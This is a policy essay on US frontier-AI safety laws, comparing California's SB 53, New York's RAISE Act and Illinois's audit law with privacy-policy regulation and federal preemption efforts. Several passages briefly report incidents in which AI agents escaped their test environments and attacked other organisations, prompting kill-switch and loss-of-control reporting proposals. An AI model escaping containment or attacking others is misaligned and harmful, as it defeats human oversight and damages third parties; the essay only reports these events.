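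If either case succeeds, developers will have a reason to keep their public safety promises that has little to do with the sponsors' work in 2025. A successful case would also complicate the sponsors' claim that nothing compelled companies to keep their word before SB 53. A company that lied about its safety practices was already at risk under general law. SB 53 added a duty to make certain promises and made breaking them an offence even if nobody was misled.

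### New York's preparations

New York will begin enforcing the RAISE Act in January 2027. Because the law requires companies to register, the state's new office will know which ones it supervises before anything goes wrong. California's attorney general had to use subpoenas to find out what OpenAI knew, and says the company's answers included little that wasn't already public.

If New York's office used its rulemaking power to make companies send it their frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to choose which of their two documents to submit, and could hardly deny afterwards that it was binding. The office could also ask a developer with two frameworks to explain how they relate, the question the Midas Project and OpenAI were arguing about in September.

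As it stands, New York's law would not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, because it covers essentially the same incidents as California's, and its faster deadline applies only to reportable incidents. But the office could add a reporting requirement without new legislation, so New York could be the first of the two states to require reports when a model escapes control without injuring anyone. A developer might challenge a rule that went too far beyond the definition in the act.

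Under New York's registration rules, a large developer could lose the right to operate a frontier model in the state for failing to file a form, but would only be fined for ignoring its safety framework.

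## Whether laws built on promises raise standards or freeze them

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a method of regulation that legal scholars studied long before anyone applied it to AI. The government makes each company write its own safety rules and punishes the company for breaking them. The scholars who recommended this method knew it could fail because a company might write rules that commit it to very little. Events since May 2026 offer a partial test. Illinois has added audits to the California model, California's governor has proposed safety standards written by the state, and politicians in Washington have tried to limit what states may require.

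### Company rules with public penalties

Ayres and Braithwaite called the method enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, a regulator makes each company write rules suited to its own operations. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lenient, and public interest groups may comment. The company runs its own compliance team, the regulator audits that team, and breaking the approved rules is an offence.

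They expected benefits because a company knows its own operations better than an inspector does, can revise its rules faster than a legislature can, and has little excuse for ignoring a rule it wrote. They also warned that companies would try to write rules that evaded the spirit of the law, and that compliance staff could never be fully independent of their company.

SB 53 follows this model in having companies write their own rules and the state enforce them, but no official approves the rules and no one audits compliance. Approval was Ayres and Braithwaite's main protection against lenient rules. New York will come a little closer to the model. According to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help the RAISE Act's supervisory office review the frameworks that companies submit. This review is still weaker than approval,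 because the act gives the office no express power to reject a framework.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that regulators need a range of penalties. A regulator should begin with persuasion and warnings, move on to fines, and be able to suspend a company's licence if those fail. Most companies will cooperate early if they know the regulator can escalate. California's attorney general can only fine a company for breaking its framework, and has no stronger penalty to use if the company pays and continues.

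A government can regulate how a company plans instead of telling it which equipment to use or what result to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argued that planning rules make most sense when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers use different methods and safeguards, and no inspector can measure how close a company came to a catastrophe that didn't happen. But a regulator who cannot measure results will also struggle to tell a sincere plan from one written only to comply, so planning rules work best where a company already has its own reasons to plan well.

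There is some evidence that planning rules change behaviour. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American states that made factories write plans for reducing toxic pollution. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere, but the effect faded after about six years. Pollution is easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so a regulator could see whether the plans were working. AI regulators may not find out whether developers' safety plans work until much later, if at all.

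Governments have also combined companies' own plans with limits set by regulators. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture made meat and poultry plants write their own plans for controlling contamination and set limits on salmonella. Plants could choose their methods but not how much salmonella was acceptable. SB 53 lets developers decide both their methods and how much risk is acceptable.

### What happened to privacy policies

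In 2003, California passed a law much like SB 53. The Online Privacy Protection Act, in force since July 2004, requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties it may share them with. The act does not limit what a site may collect or sell, so a company can sell all the information it collects and still comply if it discloses this in its policy.

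The parallel extends to enforcement. A website operator breaks the 2003 act by violating its own policy, either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially. An operator with no policy has 30 days to post one after the state notifies it. Trade associations sought a similar grace period in SB 53 and did not get it. The act has no fine of its own, so prosecutors use the Unfair Competition Law, the statute under which California is now suing OpenAI.

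Federal regulators reached a similar position without a specific statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against deceptive business practices, and in the late 1990s it began to treat a broken privacy promise as deception. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case, accusing the web-hosting company GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used its members' information. Such cases usually end in an order, and the large fines come later if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order.

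This kind of enforcement cannot reach a company that promises nothing. The FTC partly closed that gap by bringing cases over practices that were unfair, whether or not they were deceptive. In 2004, for example, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, of renting out customers' information after promising not to, then rewriting its policy and applying the new version to information it had already collected. The agency treated the retroactive change as unfair in itself. SB 53 has no similar rule, so a developer may apply a loosened framework to a model it has already trained.

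The privacy law did get companies to publish their policies. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, however, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected more than a million policies spanning two decades and found that the typical policy had doubled in length and become harder to read. The policies also consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. Other laws, including Europe's 2018 data protection regulation, shaped these policies too, so the problems can't all be attributed to the 2003 act. Still, Brookings raised the same worry about SB 53, asking whether transparency reports would contain meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate.

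The 2003 act did not stop California from passing a stronger law, but the state took 15 years to do so. In 2018, under pressure from a campaign to put a similar measure on the ballot, the legislature gave consumers the right to stop companies from selling their information.

SB 53 has an important advantage over laws that enforce privacy policies. Fewer than ten companies write frontier AI frameworks under SB 53, and researchers, journalists and rival developers read them closely, while millions of websites post privacy policies that hardly anyone reads. A vague sentence is therefore more likely to embarrass an AI developer than a shopping site.

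### Whether companies will promise less

A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Critics of laws like SB 53 fear that companies will make fewer, because rewriting a commitment costs less than running a test. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine.

| Maximum fine | Developer with revenue of $500 million | Developer with revenue of $20 billion |
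|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.015% |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, and one with $500 million earns it in about 17.5 hours.

A company's expected fines also depend on how many of its promises an outsider could check, how often it breaks one, and how often the state can prove it. To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose two developers behave identically and each release five models a year. One has written ten checkable promises that apply to every release, such as running a named test or having outsiders attack its safeguards. The other describes the same practices with phrases like "as appropriate" and has written only one promise that a court could apply. Both fail to do 2 percent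 of what they set out to do.

| | Precise framework | Vague framework |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable promises over the year | 50 | 5 |
| Provable breaches at a 2% failure rate | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected fines if the state catches half, at $1 million each | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected fines if an audit raises that to 90% | $900,000 | $90,000 |

The company that wrote precise promises faces ten times the expected fines for the same conduct, so the critics are right that fines discourage precision. But the gap in the third row is only $450,000 a year, too little to decide how a company with billions in revenue writes its safety policy. Bad publicity, legal fees and the risk that a framework becomes evidence in another lawsuit probably matter more, and they also fall harder on the company with precise promises.

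The small fine also weakens the incentive to keep promises. If a legislature raised the maximum to $100 million, the fine would be a serious deterrent, but vagueness would also be worth $45 million a year. Better detection has the same side effect, since the audit in the last row widens the gap from $450,000 to $810,000. Larger fines and audits therefore work best alongside a rule on how specific a framework must be. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is a modest version of such a rule. Illinois wrote its law after New York's but used California's looser wording.

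Companies also have reasons to be precise. Customers and governments may want to know what a developer will do, and staff are more likely to follow a clear rule than a vague one. The evidence since SB 53 took effect is mixed. OpenAI wrote a new framework with numbered risk levels that critics could check, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The fear that companies will make vaguer commitments is reasonable, but one year is too short to confirm it. Competition alone can also explain a weaker promise.

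### Whether a weak law becomes the ceiling

A legislature that has passed a modest law may lose interest in the subject, and companies can point to the law whenever someone proposes a stricter one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It said the law lacks a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, and any power to respond to an emergency. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The group added that Newsom had said the bill "does a little, not enough".

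Illinois was the next state to pass such a law, and it went further than California. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires large frontier developers to write and follow a framework covering the same ten subjects as California's. The legislature took the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the registration rule and the $1 million and $3 million fines from New York, and employee protection from California. Unlike either state, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the act's transparency and framework rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks.

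Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor whatever materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Failing to hire an auditor is itself a violation.

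The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also gives 2028 for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the statute applies the later date only to the framework and the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the whistleblower rules to 2027, consistent with the statute. The first audit reports may not be public until late 2028 or later.

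An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. The auditor should notice if a company released a model without a safeguard it had promised, but would have no deviation to report if the company had deleted the promise first. The act also does not require auditors to identify passages too vague to check, as an abandoned draft of SB 53 would have. The audits may still have an effect outside Illinois, because a company that publishes a single framework for all three states will also publish an audit of it, which California's attorney general can read for signs that the company broke California's law.

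### California returns to its own law

California's legislature took up audits again in 2026, more cautiously than Illinois. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from checking AI systems for compliance with state law starting in 2029, and SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise. No developer has to hire either kind of auditor. Commissioning an audit under SB 813 may help a developer in court, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm that its model caused.

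That offers developers a reward for accepting scrutiny, whereas SB 53 relied on a penalty. It may appeal most to companies that expect to pass. CBS News reported that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Her new law regulates the people who check compliance, but developers still write the rules they are checked against.

Nine days later, after a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom issued an executive order. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he told two state agencies to recommend how to require independent verification of SB 53 frameworks, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, require a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and widen incident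 reporting to cover loss of control. Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also brought forward deadlines under the new auditor laws by about a year.

The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, would abandon the central feature of SB 53. The Governor of California (2026) summarised the first in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*: "The state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Independent organisations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

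UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, describes a system in which licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, run them continually, and give regulators the unredacted findings. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, they could order an immediate halt, which the developer could then challenge in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

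CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals that go beyond SB 53:

- a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, instead of 15 days;
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees;
- disclosure of how much computing power a developer uses to automate AI development;
- possibly, state officials assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

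The last proposal responds to a weakness that auditors admit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they are invited back. Illinois's ban on financial interests does not remove this pressure, because a company can choose a different auditor the next year.

These proposals would supply much of what Ayres and Braithwaite thought enforced self-regulation needed. State standards would limit how lenient a company's rules could be, and the shutdown power would give officials a threat beyond a fine. But none of them is law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety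 Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, pledged to move quickly on legislation in January.

So far, SB 53 has not frozen standards at the state level. Illinois exceeded it within a year of its signing, and Newsom, who signed it, wants to go much further. The evidence that SB 53 caused this rise is weaker. Newsom's order did rely on companies' existing frameworks, since it sought to have outsiders verify them, and a state without frameworks would have had to establish them first. But CalMatters attributes his change of mind to the hacking incidents and public alarm, and nothing in any company's framework prompted it. Concern about danger did more to produce these proposals than the sponsors' appeal to companies' promises. Without the incidents, California might have left SB 53 unchanged for as long as it did its 2003 privacy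 law.

### A federal ceiling

The objection has more force against a national law, because Congress could prevent states from improving on it. Federal preemption can set a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which also overrides stricter ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a state legislature can return to a subject every year, whereas updating a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement on the need. A promise-based law with a federal ceiling would let companies weaken their own frameworks while barring states from responding.

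Two bipartisan proposals in 2026 would have limited state regulation of AI. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If "new" means obligations adopted after the federal act, SB 53 would survive but California could not strengthen its core duties, almost exactly the freeze that critics feared.

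The bill would have required independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, according to National Law Review. States would have lost the power to go further, but the bill's requirements would have been stricter than SB 53's.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the bar on state obligations with a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Under a floor, courts would face the difficult question of whether a state law that required more disclosure but carried smaller fines was "more protective" than the federal one.

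A developer may satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires audits substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. This condition prevents companies from opting for a weaker federal law, but it could not protect the state's standard from a federal statute that expressly preempted state law.

California has already lost a disclosure case to preemption. In 2012 its attorney general sued Delta Air Lines under the 2003 privacy act because the airline's phone app had no privacy policy. The courts dismissed the case, ruling that a federal law deregulating airlines overrode the state's claim. It made no difference that Delta could have complied just by publishing a document.

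The White House has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, contends that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Federal pressure can still work when its legal basis is doubtful. Colorado rewrote its broader 2024 AI law as a notice-based one before any court ruled on suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department.

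The closest comparison with SB 53 is a bill that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed in 2026. It would have required developers above SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also included child protection plans and let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, but this did not help Fiefia because the administration objected to state regulation of the subject.

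There is still a reasonable case for a single national rule. At a Washington panel in December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler also accepted the value of consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. State laws on frontier models also differ less than critics of the patchwork suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the laws of California, New York and Illinois were similar enough to have created a de facto national standard.

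### Who gains from the rules

A law that copies the leading companies' practices may protect them from competitors, because they have already paid for compliance. The framework duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, which exempts startups but not a company that has just crossed that line. If a framework, an audit and the lawyers to manage them cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent. Brookings mentions a related worry that companies may arrange their affairs to stay just under the thresholds.

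In Illinois, incumbents supported stricter rules and helped shape them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the state's AI accountability bill throughout, and Anthropic's head of state relations praised Illinois for setting "a new standard" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Legislators amended the audit clause to address concerns from Anthropic and others, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The House then passed the bill 110 to 0. TechNet, whose membership is much broader, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

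Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the bill's audits is compatible with entrenchment, but a company may also support a rule because it thinks the rule is right. The bill is a rough test of whether earlier promises explain a company's support. Anthropic had already promised to commission independent reviews, but OpenAI, which also supported the audits, was not among the companies known to have made that promise. Both companies sell to customers nationwide and had an interest in a settled set of rules, which may explain their support better than any promise.

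Self-written rules limit entrenchment in one respect, because a newcomer can write a modest framework suited to its own models instead of copying Anthropic's. Uniform state standards would remove that freedom, so the November recommendations could make frameworks less vague but worsen entrenchment. Much depends on which developers the standards cover. The governor's release describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News refers to major developers. If California applied them to every developer, it would give up the exemption for smaller developers, which has been the sponsors' main answer to the entrenchment objection.

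### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after Newsom's order, the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises with President Trump, in an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News lists the companies as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, and reports that the accord is, by its own description, a joint commitment and a statement of principles. The companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. All four developers whose promises Wiener's office cited in 2025 signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 and 2024 commitments, are not on CBS News's list.

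A state legislator could use the accord as the sponsors of SB 53 used the Seoul commitments, arguing that a bill requiring an outside auditor would only add a penalty to what six companies have already promised. Illinois already has such a law, and the accord gives other states a new reason to copy it. The accord would help them much less in setting standards. "Robust internal controls" describes no test, threshold or safeguard, so a legislature that codified the phrase would have to define it or let each company do so. California let companies decide in 2025 and is now reconsidering.

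The companies and the administration can use the same document to argue the opposite, that the industry has accepted outside scrutiny and the states don't need to regulate it. OpenAI argued this in 2025, citing its European and federal commitments. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm WilmerHale contrasted the accord with California's approach and said the accord endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight.

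Turning promises into law might also make companies less willing to promise anything. That prospect did not stop the six companies from signing nine months after SB 53 took effect, though it may have affected what they were willing to sign. The principles reported from the White House are harder to check than the Seoul commitments, but the administration's dislike of regulation could explain that just as well as the companies' caution.
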